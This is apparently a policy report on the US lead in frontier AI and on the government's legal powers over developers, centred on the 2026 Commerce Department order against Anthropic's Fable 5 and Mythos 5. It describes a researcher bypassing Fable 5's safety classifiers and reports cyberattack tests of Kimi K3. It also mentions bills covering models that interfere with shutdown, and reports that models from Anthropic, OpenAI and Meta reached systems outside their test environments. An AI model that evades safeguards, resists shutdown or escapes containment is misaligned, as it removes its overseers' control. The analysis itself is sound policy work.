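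Public tests also favor followers, because developers can prepare for them, deliberately or not. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind. But CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that no developer could have seen. Mowshowitz expects Kimi K3 to do worse in practical use than on benchmarks, partly because Moonshot ran it at maximum effort and because it learned some of its answers from other models through distillation.

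Better tests would therefore probably measure a larger gap. Epoch's method reduces the problem because a saturated benchmark does little to separate strong models on its scale, but it still needs enough hard tests that developers have not prepared for.

### Differences by field

A general index can hide a large lead in one field and a small one in another. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics scale but scored 164 on the software engineering scale, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A government that wanted help with software would have done worse with OpenAI's model than with Anthropic's, even while OpenAI led overall.

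The difference is larger for cyberattacks. According to the newsletter TheWhiteBox, Epoch found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in this field and clearly above GPT-5.5. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, but GPT-5.5 led by 71% to 66% on a set of hacking puzzles.

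Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models in tests of cyberattack ability. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked it to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already threaten a small, poorly defended network.

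These results seem to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in cyber skills. Both can be true, because the four-month figure measures the time since the last American model that GLM-5.2 could match, not how far American developers have advanced since then. If Chinese developers need more than four months to repeat that advance, the real lead is longer.

The testers had also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which block many dangerous requests from ordinary customers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal with an ordinary account, the American models' lead is therefore smaller in practice than in the tests, but an intelligence agency with special access could benefit from the full lead.

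### The delay before government users get a model

None of these measurements record when a government agency can start using a model. Officials may have to negotiate a contract, check the model's security and install it on a classified network. If these steps took three months, the state's usable lead in July would have been 1.4 months instead of 4.4, and a lead of eight months in November would fall to five.

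jhallard describes an invented dispute in which the government forces a developer to hand over an existing model. Within a quarter, rivals have overtaken it, and within a year it may be worse than what hobbyists can run at home. The essay allows that this matters little for military systems that need reliability more than the latest capability, but it matters a great deal for cyberwarfare.

The Chinese government also has delays, which partly offset the American ones. The Chinese delays may be shorter, because Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on the day of its release, so a Chinese agency with enough chips could have run the model without asking the company.

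## What US law lets the government do to a private AI developer

How long the US government must wait for a model depends partly on what it can order the developer to do. Congress wrote most of the relevant laws with steel mills, weapons exports, sanctions and patents in mind, and officials now apply them to companies that offer AI models over the internet. Under them, officials can make a developer stop serving foreigners within hours, at least until a court rules on the order, but they would struggle to make it train a model against its will.

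### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. It began with seven titles, but Congress let four expire in 1953, including the one on requisitioning property, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that remain. Title I covers orders to companies. Title III lets the government offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments, which may persuade a company to expand but cannot force it to. Title VII includes the rules on voluntary agreements between companies.

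Title I of the Defense Production Act contains a routine power and a much broader one, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. The routine power lets the president require that a government order "take priority over performance under any other contract". Officials attach a priority rating to the order, and the company must fill that order before serving other customers. Agencies do this regularly, including for software. A rated order to a frontier developer would give the government priority access to the same model that everyone else buys, and that priority matters most when computing power is short.

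The broader power lets the president require a company to accept a contract it is capable of fulfilling, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers appropriate. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War and redirected vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. Presidents have otherwise hardly used allocation since the 1950s, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise get it without causing hardship in the civilian market. Advanced chips might well qualify, but a model is harder to call scarce, because a developer with enough chips can serve any number of customers.

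Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a rated order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale, but the department can override either objection. Because disobeying an order is a crime, a company that thinks one is unlawful would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges sometimes grant within days.

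These orders matter mainly for the use test, but they may matter somewhat for transfer too. The act's definition of national defense includes military or critical-infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, so a president could argue that a rated order may cover a model for an ally's power grid. A court would still have to accept that access to a model counts as such assistance, and the developer could object if it did not already sell what the ally wanted.

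### Why retraining is harder to compel than delivery

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Anthropic kept its limits on military use, Bloomberg Law reported in *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Officials might have wanted the existing Claude model without the contract terms that forbid mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, or they might have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused such work.

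The legal question is whether the DPA covers products a company does not already make. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have held that it does. Baker argues that it does not, because Congress would have had to state such a large power clearly and did not. The regulation on items "not supplied" supports Baker's reading, as does the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which judges are reluctant to read vast powers into ambiguous wording.

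If the Pentagon only wanted different contract terms, it could argue that the product would be unchanged, since the weights and capabilities would be the same. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government. That seems right, because Congress expressly let the president set conditions, and the Commerce Department can override a company's usual terms of sale.

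Retraining would change the model's weights. Engineers would have to choose new training examples, run the training and test the result, producing a model that the company had never offered. The government's best argument for requiring this work is that the DPA defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. But courts have been reluctant to make companies build things that undermine their own products. When the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The FBI relied on a law that only fills gaps in court procedure, so the government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which does grant a power to compel.

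Anthropic could also argue under the First Amendment that its training decisions are editorial choices and that the government would be forcing it to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection is protected expression, though several justices questioned how far that principle goes.

Retraining is also harder to check than access. An agency knows at once whether it has access to a model, but it may need months to discover that a retrained model still refuses certain requests or has become worse at something else. It would also have to prove that the company could have done better. The DPA therefore gives the government a fairly strong claim to use what a developer already sells, but a weak claim to direct what the developer builds.

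### Information demands and voluntary agreements

The Defense Production Act also lets the president demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later president could restore the reporting requirement without a new law, as long as the act remains in force.

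Information alone does not meet any of the five tests, but the government has to know that a model exists before it can ask for it. Reports would matter most for models that developers use internally or release only to selected partners. The maximum fine for ignoring a demand is $10,000, and Anthropic took in that much about every seven seconds in the second quarter of 2026. Developers have stronger reasons to comply, such as protecting their government contracts and reputations.

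Voluntary agreements come closer to meeting the direction test. Competitors who agree to delay their products normally risk an antitrust suit. Under the DPA, the government can sponsor an agreement between competitors for national defense, and companies that act within its terms have a legal defense against such a suit. In the invented three-firm example, firm B took first place when firm A paused alone. Under an approved agreement, all three could promise to pause together or to follow the same rules for guarding their model weights.

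But no company has to join. A developer that expects to gain while its rivals wait has a strong reason to stay out, and the others might then refuse as well. Some AI company employees support such coordination. *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), an article published by Rep. Lieu's office, reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies asked the federal government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development.

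### The DPA's expiry date

Most of the DPA's powers are temporary. They were due to end on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap spending law extended them to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The president signed the law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Unless Congress renews the powers again, agencies will not be able to issue new rated contracts after December 11. Existing rated contracts would continue, as the law firm Haynes Boone explained in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* when the act lapsed in late 2025.

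The Defense Production Act's provision on voluntary agreements has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). If the act lapsed, the government could therefore still sponsor cooperation between developers but could not place new priority orders with them.

A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the DPA until 2031 but narrow it. The president could use Title I only for a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A version submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) as a proposed amendment would also bar the government from controlling the civilian distribution of any material for more than a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. The emergency requirement may restrain presidents less than it appears to, since they declare national emergencies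 themselves. President Trump declared one in 2019 over foreign threats to American information technology.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes a public rule that adds an item to a control list, and exporters then need a license to send that item to certain countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added model weights to the list and capped chip exports by country. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, removing model weights from the list.

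BIS can also act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. BIS can send the letter confidentially and without public comment, and has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so if three developers sell equally dangerous models, BIS has to write to all three. If the letters name particular models, BIS has to write again when the developers release new ones.

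Export controls also apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. If model weights required an export license, an engineer on a temporary visa could not handle them without permission.

That would help with retention, because it closes one route by which weights and training methods could leave the country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein warns that it could also shut out researchers the developer needs to fix the problem that worried the government, and make it harder for American companies to hire abroad. A license can let named employees keep working, but the developer must wait for it.

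Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A developer that wants to overturn a BIS letter must therefore argue mainly that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which makes the definition of an export unusually important.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that officials were regulating a service that anyone can call at any time under rules designed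 for the transfer of an identifiable item.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the best-developed case against the government. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one, because neither reveals the underlying technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A Fable customer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, so on this view Anthropic has released none of them.

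The government can reply that access to a model is a slow form of transfer, because other developers can use that access to distill it. Anthropic would have trouble denying this, since it has often accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of distilling its models.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay reasons that if the risk of reconstruction does not count as a release, the risk of distillation should not count either. The analogy is helpful but not decisive, because BIS wrote an explicit exclusion for object code but not for AI models. The government could argue that the exclusion was necessary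 because the general rule would otherwise have applied to object code.

Rozenshtein suggests that the model's answers might be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use the items they cover, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Detailed instructions for building such a tool could qualify, and a developer that provides them to a user abroad has clearly sent information out of the country. But most answers are recipes, summaries and ordinary code. This theory would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. Whether they could was the main factual dispute between Anthropic and the government.

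The letter was also broader than some of the law it cited. It restricted citizens of every foreign country, but one of its two legal bases was a regulation on military-intelligence users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other was a provision of the 2018 act that permits interim controls on emerging technology. Anthropic might also rely on an exception for software that is already widely available, though that exception fits open-weight models better than Fable.

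In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote use, which gives some support to the view that remote use is not yet an export. Sen. McCormick's office, in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), stated that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access. This is evidence of how legislators understood the law, but they sometimes pass bills only to remove a doubt.

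On balance, the government has the weaker argument for restricting ordinary customers. It has a better argument for restricting a foreign developer that sends millions of automated questions, and its strongest is for controlling the weights. An order limited to weights, suspected distillers and specified kinds of dangerous answers would be easier to defend than a ban on every foreign user.

Even a lawful ban may achieve little if other companies sell the same capability. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a sensitive capability, even if that capability is available elsewhere. Anthropic relied on the first approach in its defense, arguing that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Hoefer considers the second, broader approach easier to administer,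 and points out that officials cannot take back a capability once it has spread.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then block dealings with foreign persons. The Treasury Department's sanctions office carries out many of these orders. The act avoids much of the argument over exports because it covers dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, and sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services. Treasury can bind every American company with one rule, so no competitor can take the customers that another developer gives up.

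In the Berman Amendment, Congress barred the president from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials", which include books, films and news. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied partly on this exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A company called Legion Legaltech made a similar argument about Fable in a lawsuit filed on June 23, 2026.

It is uncertain whether a model's answers qualify for the exception for informational materials. They are text, and the exception covers any medium. But the Harvard Law Review essay describes the sanctions rules as protecting informational materials that already exist, and a model writes its answer only after the customer asks. A developer would have a stronger claim for a finished report written by a model than for continued access to the model.

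According to the essay, IEEPA is an even weaker basis than export law for the order against Fable. One possible basis under the act, the 2019 emergency over information technology, was aimed at imports and requires officials to identify particular foreign adversaries. Officials would have difficulty applying it to all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries. Sanctions against a single Chinese developer would be a much more conventional use of IEEPA. But the Supreme Court has shown that it will limit the act, having struck down emergency tariffs imposed under it.

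IEEPA therefore helps with exclusion, and somewhat with retention if the government sanctions people who steal or distill models. It does not let the president order a developer to supply a model to anyone.

### Purchasing rules and supply-chain exclusions

The government can also set conditions as a customer. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts include "any lawful use" terms within 180 days. A developer may refuse such a contract, but it then loses the Pentagon's business.

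Competition between developers strengthens the government's position. By late February other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too, according to Rozenshtein. A sole supplier could have held out more easily. Losing access to the best model would still set the government back, at times by more than half of the American lead.

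The government can also use contracts to help prevent the theft of a model, since an agency may require strict security for the systems it uses. But those requirements may not cover the copies of the model that serve commercial customers, and a thief would need to steal only one of them.

Supply-chain rules let the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive systems. Congress wrote them for cases where an adversary might sabotage a product or hide unwanted functions in it. The Pentagon must find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify Congress. An essay in Lawfare, an online publication on national-security law, argued that the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk exceeded the statute and lacked the required findings.

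An exclusion of this kind does not help with the exclusion test, because the company can still sell to foreigners. It also makes it harder for the government to use the model itself. It is mainly useful as a threat that may persuade a developer to change its terms. Rozenshtein noted that the Pentagon's threats were contradictory, because officials described Anthropic as a supply chain risk while suggesting that national defense required its product.

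### Invention secrecy and classification

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep an invention secret when publishing a patent on it could harm national security. The patent office shows relevant applications to defense agencies, and if one of them objects, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor not to disclose the invention. The order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it. The inventor may claim compensation.

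The government's power to impose secrecy orders on patent applications is of little use against a developer that protects its training methods as trade secrets, because a company that never applies for a patent gives the patent office nothing to review. Even where an order applies, its penalties for disclosure may deter an engineer from publishing a method, but the engineer still knows it.

President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. Anthropic's commercial weights don't meet that condition merely because they are powerful, but a version that Anthropic trained for an agency on classified data probably would.

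Congress made an exception for nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts information about their design even if a private person works it out without government help. Congress could create a similar category for algorithmic secrets, which would be the strongest retention power on this list. It would also make models harder to use and improve, because only people with security clearances could work on the restricted parts, and many of the developers' researchers are foreign nationals.

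### Bills that would change the list

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again. In November, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* on the hopes of Chamber of Progress, an industry coalition, for the incoming Democratic majority in the next Congress.

The Remote Access Security Act would largely settle the argument over prompts. It would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The definition depends on the user's nationality and distance from the server, and the user need not be abroad, so it appears to cover a foreign student in California who uses a model running in Texas. The department would have to keep congressional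 committees informed about its planned rules but would not need their approval.

The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). It reached the Senate the next day, and Congress Docket listed no later action as of June (*Remote Access Security Act*). A Senate version, also called the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), has sponsors from both parties. It would strengthen exclusion considerably, but neither version would help the government use a model or deliver it to a partner.

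The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, concerns accidents. It would cover companies that sell access to models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, if they earned at least $500 million from those models in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from answering and shut it down.

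The Department of Homeland Security could order such steps once it determined that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include a model interfering with a shutdown instruction, escaping its developer's control, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Fines for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) also reported. The maximum daily fine is about 16% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

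The bill has some gaps. It excludes incidents during structured testing, although the incidents its supporters cite began in tests. A court might decide that a test ends when the model breaks into an outside company, but the text leaves this open. The shutdown powers apply to running models, so officials could not use them to order a general pause in training. A developer that kept its best model entirely for internal use might also argue that the bill did not cover it.

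The main bill on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Mollenkamp reported that the same sponsors had published a discussion draft in June that would override state laws on AI development for three years.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought a committee session on the FRONTIER Act in September and new language on containing AI models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill would give officials more information and some influence over how developers manage risk, but such standards fall far short of a power to choose what a company builds.

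Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a provision that would override some state laws. The Kill Switch Act would let officials act immediately, with court review only afterward. This suits an emergency better than Anthropic's draft does, but offers less protection against a mistaken or politically motivated order.

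### The existing powers and the five tests

Current US law gives the government the most power to deny others access to a developer's AI, although whether that power covers ordinary foreign customers is disputed. The government also has a good claim to use products that developers already sell. It relies mostly on persuasion to direct what developers do. It has only an arguable power under the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make a developer share its technology with an ally, since an export license permits a company to serve an ally but does not require it to.

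| Power | Use | Exclusion | Direction | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA orders | Strong for existing products; disputed for new terms | Little | Weak; forced retraining is doubtful | Arguable for aid to allies | None |
| DPA information demands | Show officials what exists | None | Indirect | None | Can reveal how firms guard weights |
| DPA voluntary agreements | Only if firms agree | Only if firms agree | Only if firms agree | Only if firms agree | Only if firms agree |
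| Export controls | None | Strong for weights; disputed for access | Indirect | Can permit, not compel | Moderate; limits foreign staff's access |
| Emergency economic powers | None | Strong against named foreign parties; informational materials exempt | None | None | Some deterrence |
| Purchasing rules | Good if a strong developer accepts | None | Some bargaining power | Only if firms agree | Covers contracted systems |
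| Supply-chain exclusions | Reduce it | None | Pressure only | None | Little |
| Invention secrecy | None | Little | None | None | Covers patent applications only |
| Classification | Makes it harder | Strong for government work | None | Makes it harder | Strong for government work |

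## What happened when the US government used its powers in 2026

The government's two most forceful moves against an AI developer in 2026 both targeted Anthropic. The Pentagon tried and failed to make the company drop two limits on military use. The Commerce Department then ordered it to deny foreigners access to its newest models, and within hours nobody could use them. Meanwhile, the White House sought voluntary agreements with the whole industry. All the leading developers signed the main one, which has no legal force.

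### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute was over two uses of Claude that Anthropic would not allow: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted every Pentagon AI contract to permit "any lawful use", so that only the law would limit what the military did with a model. Anthropic wanted to keep its two limits even where the law would permit those uses.

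In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, but Anthropic kept its limits. The Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and stopped dealing with it, the opposite of what it had threatened. Hegseth later wrote that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic "out of our building—forever", according to Rozenshtein, who calls the attempt to apply the label legally dubious. Anthropic went to court and was still fighting the decision in mid-June.

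The case could not give the Pentagon what it had originally wanted, which was freer use of Anthropic's model. If Anthropic wins, it loses the label but keeps its limits, and if the government wins, the Pentagon may go on excluding the company. Only an order under the Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to lift its limits, and Anthropic would probably have challenged that in court too.

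The break was also less complete than Hegseth's "forever" implies. Some months later, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly used Mythos. That work did not require Anthropic to give way on surveillance of Americans or on autonomous weapons, so both sides could accept it. Anthropic was willing to help with a great deal of national-security work, and the Pentagon lost access to that help too when it tried to punish the company over these two exceptions.

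Anthropic could refuse because the Pentagon was only one of its many customers. An arms manufacturer that sells mainly to the Pentagon would have had much more to lose.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards the company had put on any model. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

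The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that look like attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Classifiers are also a form of exclusion, but they exclude requests based on what the customer wants to do, rather than excluding customers based on who they are, as an export rule does. Anthropic could therefore sell most of the model's abilities to everyone and keep the most dangerous ones for its partners. This works only as long as the safeguards do, because anyone who got past all of them would in effect have Mythos 5.

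At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The department relied on export law, though lawyers dispute whether that law covers access to a running model.

Anthropic complied the same evening. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans also lost access to the best American model. They included the companies that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own software.

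### Sacks's account and Anthropic's account

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarizes. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that it could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He considered the weakness serious and compared what it made available to a working cyberweapon. He described the export controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

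Anthropic agrees that someone bypassed the safeguards, and says Amazon's researchers did it, but disputes how much this mattered. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration code.

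To explain the bypass, Anthropic said its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, to make it less likely that a harmful one gets through. It had made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had got past the blocks on requests within this margin but had not reached the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the bypass was. It named the models it had tested, so outsiders with access to the evidence could check the comparison, and a Chinese model with the same ability was already available. The outcome also fits its account, since the government let Fable 5 return after a fairly narrow repair. But Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, and its comparison came after officials had to decide on June 12, when nobody had finished the tests. If the bypass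 had given access to all of Mythos 5's capabilities, each day of delay would have given attackers more time to use them.

Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to act is harder to judge. Anthropic's published timeline goes from the release on June 9 to the order on June 12 and includes no earlier request to repair or withdraw the model. The company later repaired the model in about two weeks, so it evidently could have agreed to a repair. It may have thought the problem was too small to justify withdrawing the model from every customer in the meantime.

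Even on Sacks's account, the order was a poor match for the problem. A weakness in the safeguards is as useful to American criminals as to foreign ones, but the order barred only foreign nationals. It dealt with the risk only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written and shut off access for everyone.

Some people suspected a political motive. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyberattack abilities. That may have an innocent explanation, since in Sacks's account the partner's report concerned only Fable 5. Rozenshtein also notes that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. His reaction shows that at least one cabinet member saw the order as part of the older quarrel, but he did not send the letter.

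### How the export controls ended

Both sides wanted a quick settlement. Anthropic was losing sales, and a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, as Rozenshtein pointed out. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again to users worldwide the next day.

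Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The older Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5 is not allowed to answer. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

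The company made four commitments to the government on the day the controls ended:

- When a new model clearly advances abilities that matter to national security, selected agencies will get early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both.
- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and let officials test the repairs.
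- It will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- It will work with officials and competitors toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and did not present them as a condition for getting its models back. The timing suggests they helped. Some also benefit Anthropic, since a common standard would make it harder for officials to single out one developer again.

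The government gained influence over Anthropic's safeguards and earlier access to its models. It had less success with the original demand in its letter, which was about nationality, since foreigners could use Fable 5 again on July 1. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the department's concerns, particularly about foreign nationals. Officials had in effect dropped the nationality restriction and accepted better screening of customers' requests.

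Officials kept more control over Mythos 5. Anthropic had chosen the first recipients of the earlier Mythos model itself, but after June 26 the government approved the organizations that got Mythos 5 back. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to its other partners, including foreign ones. Having a say in who gets a model is more useful to a state than a simple ban, because officials can give it to the defenders they care about while withholding it from others.

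Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no law required the department's approval before Anthropic released it. For 18 days, one letter had worked like a licensing system, but without the published standards or procedure that a licensing law would normally include.

A few days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay on AI policy that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The June order gave the government that power without the outside assessment or the protection.

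Anthropic responded by starting to draft a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's tests, the June bypass would score very low on the first measure, while Sacks would presumably have given it a high score. An agreed test would have shown sooner who was right. The scale would be more credible if its drafters had less at stake, since Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power.

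### The June order on early access

Ten days before the letter, on June 2, President Trump had signed a much gentler executive order. It invited developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days. This period comes before the developer gives a model even to its trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that the order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models.

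An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted only 14. The White House abandoned that draft in May after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump had postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reported. The developers thus had a good deal of influence over the government's power to oversee them.

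Competition explains much of developers' resistance to a long review. In mid-August, Anthropic was only about three weeks ahead of OpenAI on Epoch AI's scale. If Anthropic had held back a new model for 30 days while OpenAI released one on schedule, it could have lost first place, and a 90-day review could have left it well behind. Each developer has less to fear if its rivals wait as long as it does, but a voluntary order cannot guarantee that they will.

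A company can agree to testing and still face an order later. The letter of June 12 came after Anthropic had worked with the government on its new approach for about seven weeks and on pre-release testing for nearly two years. But the June dispute is not a fair test of the new procedure, because the June 2 order's detailed rules did not yet exist and Fable 5 came out only a week after Trump signed the order.

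Officials had 60 days to write those rules and finished by August 1. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say what the rules contained, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. The rules were still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

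The large developers had already seen a preview of the framework. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed it, and described a coalition from the left and right that wanted the framework published. Hiding the details of a security test can be justified, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass. But this kind of secrecy keeps the rules from smaller competitors and the public, while the companies that officials most need to test already know them. It may also make the government more dependent on the three leading firms, if the rules are hard for others to meet.

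### The September accord

By September the White House had a new reason to seek agreements, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. On September 29 Trump met industry leaders at the White House and signed two documents with very different signatories and purposes.

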